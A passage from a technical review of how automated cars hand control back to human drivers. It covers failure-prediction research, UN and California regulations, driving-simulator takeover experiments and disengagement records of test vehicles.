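Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), at ETH Zurich, made an early attempt to predict when a human should drive. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, they trained one network to choose the steering angle and speed from a single front camera's images, and a second to predict whether the first would fail within the next two seconds. They counted it as a failure if the chosen steering angle or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount.

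The study used about 150,000 short driving sequences from Switzerland, split into three equal parts: one for training the driving network, one for training the failure predictor and one for testing. The predictor needed separate data because a network makes unusually few mistakes on the data it learned from, and a predictor trained on those data would have underestimated the failures.

In the test, the system handed the scenes with the highest predicted risk to the human. The researchers compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same share of the driving. The table shows how much safer the risk-based handovers were.

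| Difference that counted as a failure | 10% human driving | 25% human driving | 40% human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° of steering or 2 km/h | 6.9% | 19.0% | 34.9% |
| 7° or 3 km/h | 23.1% | 64.7% | 116.2% |
| 10° or 5 km/h | 52.5% | 153.7% | 349.9% |

The predictor was most useful for large deviations, perhaps because small ones are partly noise in the recordings. If "safety" here means the amount of driving per remaining failure, a gain of 153.7% implies that handing over 25% of the driving left about 30% of the large failures, while regular handovers would have left 75%. The predictor also did better than a standard estimate of the driving network's uncertainty.

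These gains are not reductions in crashes. A 5 km/h difference in speed from a human driver is often harmless, and some failures occurred at junctions because the network had no information about which way the driver wanted to go. The test also assumed that the human was always correct and could take over at once, although the average driver needs more than two seconds. Kuhn's later monitor, which predicted most failures seven seconds ahead, came closer to a usable warning.

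Hecker and colleagues acknowledged that it was often hard to tell why a scene was hazardous for the network. They suggested that a short explanation, such as "road getting too narrow", would make a takeover request much less confusing for the driver.

### When the human cannot see either

Conditions that blind a car's sensors often blind people as well. *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) cites US data on 39,690 injury crashes in fog and similar weather from 2016 to 2020, nearly half of them in darkness. In the harm formula, a takeover helps only if H(human drives) is lower than the harm of leaving the car in control, and dense fog may raise both.

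Fuchs and colleagues trained a "manager", software that chooses whether the human or the automated system should drive. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. They penalized collisions, and also frequent switching because repeated handovers are tiring and potentially dangerous. The manager had no built-in preference for either driver.

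The researchers tested the manager in simulations where poor conditions or blocked sensors impaired the human, the automated system, both or neither. The manager avoided collisions whenever at least one of the two could drive safely. Compared with a manager that chose at random, as often as once a second, the trained manager's average reward was up to 127% higher in one environment and up to 390% higher in another, and it eliminated up to 26 avoidable collisions.

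Random choice is easy to beat, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the manager would compare with a simple rule such as "hand over in fog". The human driver was also simulated, and a real driver's eyesight, attention and willingness to take over are much harder for software to estimate. The most useful result is that a handover policy should account for what the human can see.

If neither the main system nor the human is a good choice to drive, another automated system might be. Fu and colleagues warn that a human may have too little time to take over, and propose switching between several complete driving systems in the same car. Their design, Daruma, compares the systems' object lists and planned paths, scores each system for safety and selects one to drive. A majority vote would not work well, because two systems can produce different but equally safe paths.

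Researchers ran three existing driving programs, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated scenario. Even the advanced programs had weaknesses that switching to another program, sometimes a simpler one, could have covered. The simulation was open-loop, meaning the programs' plans did not control the car, so it did not test whether switching mid-manoeuvre would be safe. Switching also would not help if fog hid a lorry from all three programs.

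### UN Regulation 157: at least ten seconds for the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021, and the treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties. The regulation originally capped speed at 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

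The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". While the demand lasts, the system must keep driving and must switch off any film or game on the car's built-in screens.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the end of the motorway | Transition demand |
| Unplanned but likely event, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings | Transition demand |
| The driver does not respond | Minimal risk manoeuvre, starting no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began |
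| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Minimal risk manoeuvre, which may start at once |
| Imminent risk of collision | Emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking |

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds, so the system cannot respond to an obstacle 75 metres away with a transition demand. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. Stopping before this obstacle would require braking at 6 metres per second squared or more, so the obstacle is an imminent collision risk as soon as it becomes visible.

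The rules are meant to keep a car out of that position by tying its top speed at any moment to its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target. The system must continuously check for failures and measure this range, allowing for the ageing of the sensors. The top speed also depends on the surrounding conditions, so a car in fog has to slow down even if it detects nothing ahead.

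Under the regulation, the failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe, so a cracked camera alone would not justify skipping the ten seconds the driver gets to take over. A failed electronic control unit, a loss of power or a brake failure can count as severe.

A model error does not fit easily into any of these categories. When the network misses a lorry in clear air, no part has failed, and the measured detection range may be normal. The regulation requires the system to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, which covers a collision caused by such an error, but the required self-check would not necessarily trigger a demand for the human to take over.

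### Regulation 171: the driver never stops being responsible

UN Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Under UN rules, such a system assists the driver but never replaces them, and the driver remains responsible for driving.

The system is therefore not required to cope alone for ten seconds, and the driver has to notice a lorry that the system misses, even if no warning comes.

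### The new UN rules for automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two versions: a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits other legal systems.

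The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July. The draft becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot do so before the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which must cover handovers and what happens when the system reaches its limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global version of the rules sets no single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the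 rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

This flexibility lets a manufacturer adapt the time budget to the driver, as Liang and colleagues propose. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on how well the authorities examine each safety case.

The draft separates features that rely on a "fallback user" from features that do not. For those that do, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes a check that the user is ready before the handover. One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the working papers, covers the part of this check that concerns where the user is looking, and lists the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments as relevant areas. Looking at the windscreen does not prove that the user has understood the scene, but it does show that they are no longer looking at a phone.

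If the user does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the draft's term for the safer state after a fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for. Having a fallback user would therefore not justify a less safe automatic stop.

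China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard requires a level 3 car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so. In the United States, NHTSA (2024) proposed a voluntary national programme with two steps, depending on whether a vehicle's operation requires fallback personnel. These technical rules do not settle who is liable for a crash after a takeover request.

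### Driverless taxis: a safe stop and a remote assistant

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so *m* in the harm formula is zero. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, therefore does not require driver monitoring. The car must keep driving, slow down or stop, and may then ask someone elsewhere for help.

The harm from stopping depends on where the car stops. Regulation 157 lists possible places for a level 3 car to stop, including an emergency lane, the side of the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. Stopping in its own lane is simplest because the car does not have to check for traffic beside it. But in fog with 75 metres of visibility, the stopped car would be like the obstacle in the timing example, and a driver approaching at 30 metres per second would have about 0.4 seconds to react.

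Moving to the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs working side and rear sensors to do it. Even in a straight line, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and it must keep detecting obstacles throughout. This is a reason to stop early, while some sensors still work, and to have a backup computer that can stop the car.

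Once the car has stopped or slowed, it can contact a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images from a control centre and gives it information or advice, for example that it may drive round a parked lorry. The automated system still drives the car during remote assistance. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a data link, so any delay or loss of connection directly affects control.

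Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most collisions. Sending the images, understanding the scene and replying can easily take several seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in three seconds. Remote assistance is better suited to questions that can wait.

How much an assistant can help also depends on the cause. If the network has misclassified a lorry in a clear image, the assistant may recognise it immediately, provided the car requests help. If the lens is muddy, the assistant's view is obscured too, but they can identify the mud and send someone to clean it. In dense fog, they may be no better than the network at identifying objects.

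Fog can also cause many cars to ask for help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis needs help once every two hours, for 30 seconds at a time. On average, about four assistants would be busy. If fog then makes all 1,000 taxis ask within five minutes, the company would need about 100 assistants. With fewer, some cars would have to wait, perhaps in a traffic lane.

The UN working group listed remote assistance as a topic for future versions of the rules, and its working papers already mention remote help in particular situations. Under a British proposal for the guidance, a car with a fallback user could hand over to that person when a police officer gives an instruction. For cars without one, the manufacturer could use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive.

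## Driving-simulator experiments on whether people can take over in time

A takeover request is useful only if the driver responds in time and then drives well enough to avoid the hazard. Researchers study both mainly in driving simulators, where they can stage a near-collision without endangering anyone.

### The standard experiment

The participant sits at a steering wheel in front of large screens, sometimes inside a mock-up of a car. After a practice drive, the simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a video or does a memory task. The car then approaches a hazard, such as a crash blocking the lane, and a sound or message signals the participant to take over. Researchers vary the traffic, the task or the time budget and compare the results.

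Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. In their review of takeover studies, Liang and colleagues take this to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Some experiments measure only until the driver's hands are back on the wheel, which gives shorter times.

Researchers judge takeover quality by the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the shortest time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept the same speed and direction. Many also ask drivers how safe they felt. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) scores reaction time, the driver's own judgement and measured driving performance separately.

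### How long people take

In a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases included in the review, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments. The review lists 23 factors that affect the time, including fatigue, age, traffic and the form of the request. As an example, it cites an experiment that compared younger and older drivers, with and without a phone conversation.

| Driver and task | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
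|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task | 2.58 s | 3.52 s |
| Younger, phone conversation | 2.76 s | 3.66 s |
| Older, no other task | 2.41 s | 3.41 s |
| Older, phone conversation | 2.62 s | 3.56 s |

Dense traffic added about a second, while the phone conversation added only about 0.2 seconds. Older drivers were no slower in this experiment, but in another, where people were reading, they took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. People watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.88 seconds when the request also included vibration.

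The slowest takeover times matter more for safety than the average. Among older drivers in dense traffic with no other task, takeover times had a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds. If those times followed a bell curve, about 2% of these drivers would need more than 6.2 seconds, leaving them less than a second of a 7-second budget. The real share is probably larger, because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses.

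Drivers may take over faster in real cars. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 cases with mean takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, from which Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the simulator average, but the drivers and situations also differed, so the comparison does not show that simulators slow people down.

### Why a fast response can be a poor one

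Drivers get their hands back on the wheel in about the same time whatever the scenario, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer. When the time budget is short, drivers act sooner and tend to overreact. In one experiment in the review, they took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. A manufacturer could therefore shorten its average takeover time by giving drivers less notice.

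Drivers can also respond quickly but take the wrong action, so reaction time alone doesn't show whether a takeover succeeded. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* records which control drivers used after a takeover request in clear weather and in fog. In critical scenarios, drivers braked in more than 55% of responses, but some drivers, fewer than 30%, accelerated.

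Measures of takeover quality can also be misleading. A driver who brakes violently may keep a large distance from the obstacle and score well on time to collision, even though the manoeuvre is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, note that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road only weakly predicts a safe takeover. They modeled a driver with three limitations: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that rapidly grow larger in view, and a delay between deciding and acting. The software adjusts these limitations based on the driver's first movements, then predicts whether the next few seconds will be unsafe.

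In a 41-person test that linked a vehicle to simulated traffic, the adjusting model detected hazardous takeovers earlier and more often than a version with fixed settings. A car could use such predictions to correct a bad steering movement, making the takeover gradual while the automation still supports a driver who has only just looked up.

### The Delft experiment and adaptive time budgets

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how much time drivers need after they have taken control. At Delft University of Technology, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took control of a simulated car nine times while it was travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway. Three beeps and a message prompted them to take over when the car was 7 seconds from a collision ahead. They then had to change lanes, pass the obstacle and move back.

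The nine takeovers combined three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three difficulty levels of a memory task. In this task, a blue box moved around a screen, and participants pressed a button when its position matched the current one, the previous one or the one before that, depending on the level.

Nobody crashed. Denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering, smaller margins and lower satisfaction. The memory task also reduced margins and satisfaction but had no significant effect on braking or steering.

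The researchers focused on the takeover buffer, which is the time budget minus the takeover time. Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds did best. Every driver had the same 7-second budget, so these were the drivers who took over in 1 to 2 seconds. The result shows that quick responders drove better, but slow responders might not drive as well as them even if given more time. The experiment also could not show when a buffer becomes too long, because no buffer could exceed 7 seconds.

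Drivers who respond quickly do well, even though rushed takeovers are dangerous. When the time budget is fixed, a driver who responds sooner has more time left to manoeuvre. A shorter budget may also make drivers respond sooner, but it can leave them less time to manoeuvre.

After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. Their preferred budget closely followed the equation

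preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who needs 2 seconds to take over would therefore like about 7.9 seconds of notice, and one who needs 5 seconds would like about 10.4. Liang and colleagues derived a simpler rule from these preferences. The car predicts the driver's takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

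On average, the rule matched drivers' preferences with 13% less error than a fixed 7-second budget. This test favors the rule, because the preferences came from the same experiment that supplied the rule's numbers. The rule's budget also drops oddly, from 9.35 seconds for a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds to 8.40 seconds for one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds.

No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown. The researchers intend it for situations that are not time-critical, such as the approach to a motorway exit. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver 10 seconds before an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre. Under the Delft rule, that would be enough for drivers who take over within 4.7 seconds, but slower drivers would need an earlier request.

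### Failures without a warning

A model error usually triggers no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the danger unprompted. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane. In another experiment, even drivers who were watching the road drifted out of their lanes.

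Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested silent steering failures of different severity. In each 15-second trial, a simulated car drove itself around a bend until a constant steering error made it drift towards the edge of the road. Participants had to notice the drift and pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over. In some trials they also had to listen for particular letters and count them.

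The researchers recorded how much time remained before the car would leave the road when the driver took over. If a drift would take the car off the road in 4.7 seconds and the driver takes over after 1.5 seconds, 3.2 seconds remain. The same response to a drift that takes 2 seconds leaves half a second. Drivers responded more slowly to mild drifts, which offset part of the extra time those drifts gave them.

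Participants took over before the end of 85.6% of the trials analysed. Some of the other trials were not failures, because a mild drift might not take the car to the edge before the trial ended. But the researchers' model, which accounts for variation between drivers and within each driver's responses, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads.

These participants had unusually favourable conditions. Their only driving duty was to keep the car on the road, every trial contained some steering error, and they could see the car drift. When a network misses a stationary lorry, however, the car keeps its lane and speed, and the first sign of trouble may be that it has not started to brake.

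### Displays that show what the car perceives

A display could reveal a silent failure by showing the driver what the car has detected. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people aged 23 to 42 who were familiar with driver-assistance systems. Each faced six silent failures on a simulated urban route, either by day or by night. The hazard was visible from the start in three of the failures and hidden at first in the others, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car.

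The participants were in four groups of 12, each with a different display on the windscreen:

- no extra information;
- boxes and labels around the objects that the car had detected;
- a green line showing the path that the car planned to take;
- both the boxes and the line.

During a failure, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or the hazard had no box around it. The displays did not sound an alarm, so the driver had to notice the dangerous path or the missing box.

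Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events with reported results, about 85%. A takeover counted as successful once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10%. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the 85% is not the share of crashes avoided.

On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop if it immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who acted at the average moment would therefore have had almost no margin, and one who braked gently would probably have hit the pedestrian.

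Drivers' odds of taking over at night were about one-fifteenth of their odds by day, and they acted 0.59 seconds later. Their odds were about nine times as high when the hazard was visible as when it was hidden, and they acted 1.06 seconds sooner.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether people took over. The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the displays' standardised indirect effects through awareness, which were 0.18 for the boxes, 0.14 for the planned path and 0.10 for both together.

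That indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct one because participants rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted. Someone who had just failed to react to a pedestrian might well give a lower rating for that reason. But with only 12 people per display, the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a useful direct effect may still exist.

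Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points compared with no display, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by 20.8. Average trust was 45.7. The added trust could be a drawback, because the system was failing to detect hazards. Adding the path to the boxes also lowered awareness compared with the boxes alone, possibly because it cluttered the view.

In the paper's results, drivers' awareness was 0.25 points lower at night, although the discussion describes them as more aware then. Trust was also lower at night.

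### A car that steers towards a motorcycle

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driver's physical link to the steering wheel affects their response to a silent failure. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 people aged 23 to 36 overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road. The car kept a constant 50 km/h, so participants could avoid a crash only by steering.

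After one manual drive, each person completed eight automated drives of just over 100 seconds. In every automated drive, the car behaved as if it had not detected a particular motorcyclist, and it steered into the motorcyclist's path. The car gave no warning, but the researchers had told participants beforehand that the system might make detection errors and that they would need to intervene.

Half of the automated drives used shared control, in which the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time. The other half used traded control, in which the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel, then gradually resumed after the driver had not pushed for one second.

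| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 standard deviations longer |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations shorter |
| Strongest push on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations greater |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 standard deviations fewer |

Shared control seems to have kept drivers more involved. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to measurement, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode. The smaller difference in time to collision is easier to interpret, because they defined it the same way in both modes. George and colleagues did not design the experiment to measure how well drivers avoid crashes, so its results do not give a collision rate.

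Drivers felt more in control in drives where they had reacted more slowly, perhaps because a late correction is larger and easier to notice. They also felt highly responsible for the driving in both modes, although the automation had created the danger.

### Does it help to tell the driver the cause?

A standard takeover request does not indicate whether mud has covered the camera or the neural network has failed to recognise an object. Knowing this might help a driver decide where to look. There is some evidence that giving drivers the reason for a request helps, though it comes from related situations.

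*Information vs situation* describes an earlier simulator experiment with a car that braked automatically. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Those who heard the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", drove better and preferred the message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. The car was acting correctly when it gave these messages, so the experiment did not test a handover after a perception error.

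*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information in a take-over request with a version that gave none. In this online study of 225 people, participants given abstract information felt more aware of the situation, but their measured awareness was no better. Drivers' own reports are therefore not enough to establish that an explanation helped them.

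*Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) proposes software that would generate an explanation for the driver. It would simulate many possible next moments from the car's current state and group those with similar outcomes. If a likely group had bad outcomes, the software would find the shortest description that fit the group and announce that description to the driver.

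They also planned a simulator study to compare a general alarm with messages that named the object, its direction, or both, and with a full sentence. They expected a short phrase with the object and its direction to work best, because a sentence takes longer to hear. Their paper presents these as hypotheses and reports no results from drivers.

Some experiments already link the type of alarm to the type of problem. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, drivers got a mild signal and had 45 seconds to take over when the automated section of road was about to end. After an unexpected event, such as the loss of sensors, they got a more intense sound and a different symbol, and had 8 seconds. Drivers can then tell how urgent the problem is, which may be more useful at first than knowing its technical cause.

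None of these experiments compared the message "camera blocked" with "object not recognised". The first message could help a driver decide not to switch the automation back on a minute later, but it could also draw the driver's attention to the windscreen when it should be on the road. The system can show the second message only if one part of it has detected an object that another part cannot classify.

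The car may also get the cause wrong. In the earlier Bayesian example, the message "Camera blocked" would be wrong about a third of the time, while "Obstacle ahead, brake" would be correct for either of the two most likely causes. The uncertain diagnosis fits better in the car's log, where a mechanic can examine it later.

### False alarms and lost trust

Drivers may stop obeying takeover requests that are often wrong. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, 30 people drove with an in-car assistant that was right either 67% or 100% of the time. When drivers could ask it for information, they obeyed fewer takeover requests from the unreliable assistant. Their stated trust did not change, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the lower compliance.

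In the earlier muddy-lens example, if false alarms cut the response rate from 98% to 80%, the expected harm of a request would more than double, from 5.7 units to 12, because the car would have to stop in its lane ten times as often.

Faults that do not affect the driving can also lead people to take over. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) tested 38 people in a simulated automated car with two screen failures. In one, the turn signals silently disappeared from the displays, and in the other, a message about a ransomware attack appeared on the screen. People took over more often after the ransomware message, and their trust fell after the failures. Those who took over steered less well than the automation had, although their speed was steadier.

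Too much trust causes the opposite problem. *Do you trust me?* cites research linking higher trust to slower takeovers and to drivers who do nothing. In its own experiment, a hidden experimenter controlled a real car so that it seemed to drive itself. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. This may have been sensible, since the car was already responding, but drivers who get used to leaving such situations to the car may also do nothing when it misses a hazard.

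A monitor's alarm threshold therefore affects how drivers behave as well as how many errors are detected. Drivers may learn to ignore takeover requests if a low threshold makes them frequent, but they have little reason to stay prepared if requests are rare.

### How far simulator results apply to real roads

Simulator participants cannot get hurt, which may make some careless and others unusually calm. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* notes that some comparisons found similar results in real vehicles and moving simulators, but that people may underestimate speed in a virtual environment. The Delft simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel when they were braking too hard.

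Participants are also more alert than many drivers would be. They know researchers are watching, and they expect something to happen. In the Delft experiment, a takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. George and colleagues' participants faced a failure in every automated drive. An owner whose car has driven perfectly for months would probably respond more slowly the first time it fails to detect a lorry.

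Few experiments test the drivers who are likely to be slowest. George and colleagues recruited mainly students and researchers, and nobody in Wang and colleagues' experiment was older than 42. The Delft sample was broader, but the car had been in automated mode for less than a minute before each takeover request. Some researchers are now studying drivers who have been asleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which the seat reclines for sleep, and the driver has 30 seconds to take over before the car stops.

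### The case for and against a human fallback

The best argument for a human fallback is that people usually manage the takeover when the request is clear and early. The 57 drivers in the Delft experiment completed 513 takeovers without a crash. If the takeovers were independent, a true crash rate of up to about 0.6% would still be compatible with that record. Most people can also recognise a lorry from an angle that a network has never seen, so a driver may correctly identify an object that the model gets wrong.

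A human fallback also does not have to work every time. If the driver is too slow, a level 3 car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, provided it still has enough working sensors. An early takeover request combined with an automatic stop looks reasonable for a planned exit or for mud that builds up on a lens.

The argument is much weaker for objects the car has missed. A silent failure triggers neither a request nor an automatic stop, so a longer time budget makes no difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, alert drivers who had already practised a silent failure still did nothing in about 15% of the events. The proportion would probably be higher at level 3, where the driver may be reading.

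Better automation may make takeovers harder. As failures become rarer, drivers get less practice and have more reason to trust the car, so they may be less prepared for the failures that remain. Shared steering could keep drivers involved, but they would lose much of the freedom that makes a level 3 car attractive. A second perception channel that brakes for an object the first has missed would need no response from the driver.

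## What the records of deployed vehicles show

Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. For years these reports were the main public record of how these cars fail on real roads.

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles in its first filing. In 272 of them, or about one every 1,560 miles, the car's software detected a failure and started the handover. An error that the software did not detect was counted only if a test driver noticed it and took over.

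### Sorting 5,328 disengagements by cause

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues used the companies' own descriptions of disengagements to try to work out their causes. They collected reports of 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016, when 144 cars drove about 1.1 million miles.

Each company used its own format, so the researchers converted the scanned reports to text and built a dictionary of phrases linked to particular causes. Software then assigned each report the cause with the most matching phrases. It classified a Nissan report that the car "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a recognition failure, which belongs under machine learning. It put another Nissan report, about a software module that froze, under computing systems.

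Machine learning accounted for 64% of the disengagements, about 44% from perception and 20% from planning and control. Computing systems, a category that also includes the sensors, accounted for 33.6%.

The 64% includes sensing limitations as well as model errors in the strict sense. Banerjee and colleagues counted rain and sun glare as machine-learning problems because the network has to interpret the sensor data. The other category combines sensor faults with computing faults.

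The percentages also seem to rest on far fewer than 5,328 cases. The published breakdown covers only five companies.

| Company | Disengagements | Perception | Planning and control | Computing and sensors | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0% |
| Waymo (Google) | 464 | 53% | 10% | 36% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| Tesla | 182 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
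| Nissan | 135 | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0% |

The researchers left Tesla out of the totals because the causes of nearly all its disengagements were unknown. The other four companies reported 1,431 disengagements. Weighting each company's percentages by its number of disengagements gives 64% for machine learning and 33% for computing and sensors, almost exactly the published result.

Volkswagen's records show many computer faults and few neural network errors, which may be a result of how the company reports disengagements. All its disengagements were automatic, meaning that the car started them. A car can hand over control by itself only when it detects a problem, and it can detect a frozen program much more easily than a lorry it has missed. One typical Volkswagen entry reads "watchdog error", which means that a timer detected that a program had stopped responding.

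### Why the companies' counts do not compare

The companies also differed in what they counted. Mercedes-Benz reported a disengagement about every 1.8 miles and Waymo one about every 2,300 miles. Waymo's cars were probably better, but a gap of more than a thousandfold must also reflect different routes, test methods and reporting criteria. Bosch and GM Cruise described all their disengagements, 44% of the total, as planned tests. Volkswagen's records include a driver reaction time of nearly four hours, which the researchers suspect is a mistake.

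Sources don't agree on which handovers the vehicle started. Banerjee and colleagues classify 50% of Waymo's disengagements over two reporting periods, or about 233, as automatic. Google had counted 272 in the first period alone, so the two counts must be based on different definitions.

The latest disengagement figures cover the year to November 2025, when cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had one disengagement every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles a year earlier. The increase in disengagements could be due to worse software, harder routes or more cautious test drivers. The DMV warns that it did not design the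 reports for comparing companies.

The figures also omit cars that operate under a deployment permit. Waymo's 3.3 million test miles therefore leave out its commercial driverless service, where the public is most likely to encounter its cars.

### California's replacement for disengagement reports

California dropped disengagement reports in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to include precautionary and routine interventions along with real failures. Companies must now report a takeover only if it was a response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably.

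California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* gives companies nine codes for the cause and tells them to enter all that apply. The codes include software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. The table shows which codes would most naturally fit the four causes of misidentification.

| Cause | Most natural code |
|---|---|
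| Model error | Software issue |
| Sensor fault | Hardware issue |
| Computing fault | Hardware issue or software issue |
| Sensing limitation | Weather conditions |

Fixed codes are better than a dictionary of phrases, but a network that misses a lorry in clear weather would still get the same code as a program that freezes. A cracked lens and a failed processor would also share a code. Readers would need the plain-language description, which the form also requires, to tell these failures apart.

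The new definition may exclude some of the most important errors. If a test driver brakes for a lorry that the network missed while every part was working, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that the driver was being cautious. The old reports had many faults, but they could include such a case.

Driverless cars do not use this form, since they have no driver to take over. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), their companies report immobilisations instead. A car that stops because mud has covered a sensor may therefore appear in the data, while one that drives on without detecting a pedestrian appears only if it crashes or a police officer reports a violation. The first monthly reports were due on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly ones on 30 September.

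### Tesla's cameras and the monitor that should notice glare

California's disengagement reports never covered systems below level 3, so they do not include FSD (Supervised), the level 2 version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that most owners use. The fullest public record of its perception problems comes from a federal investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust.

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system to its cars to identify when visibility was too poor for the cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation of this system on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility.

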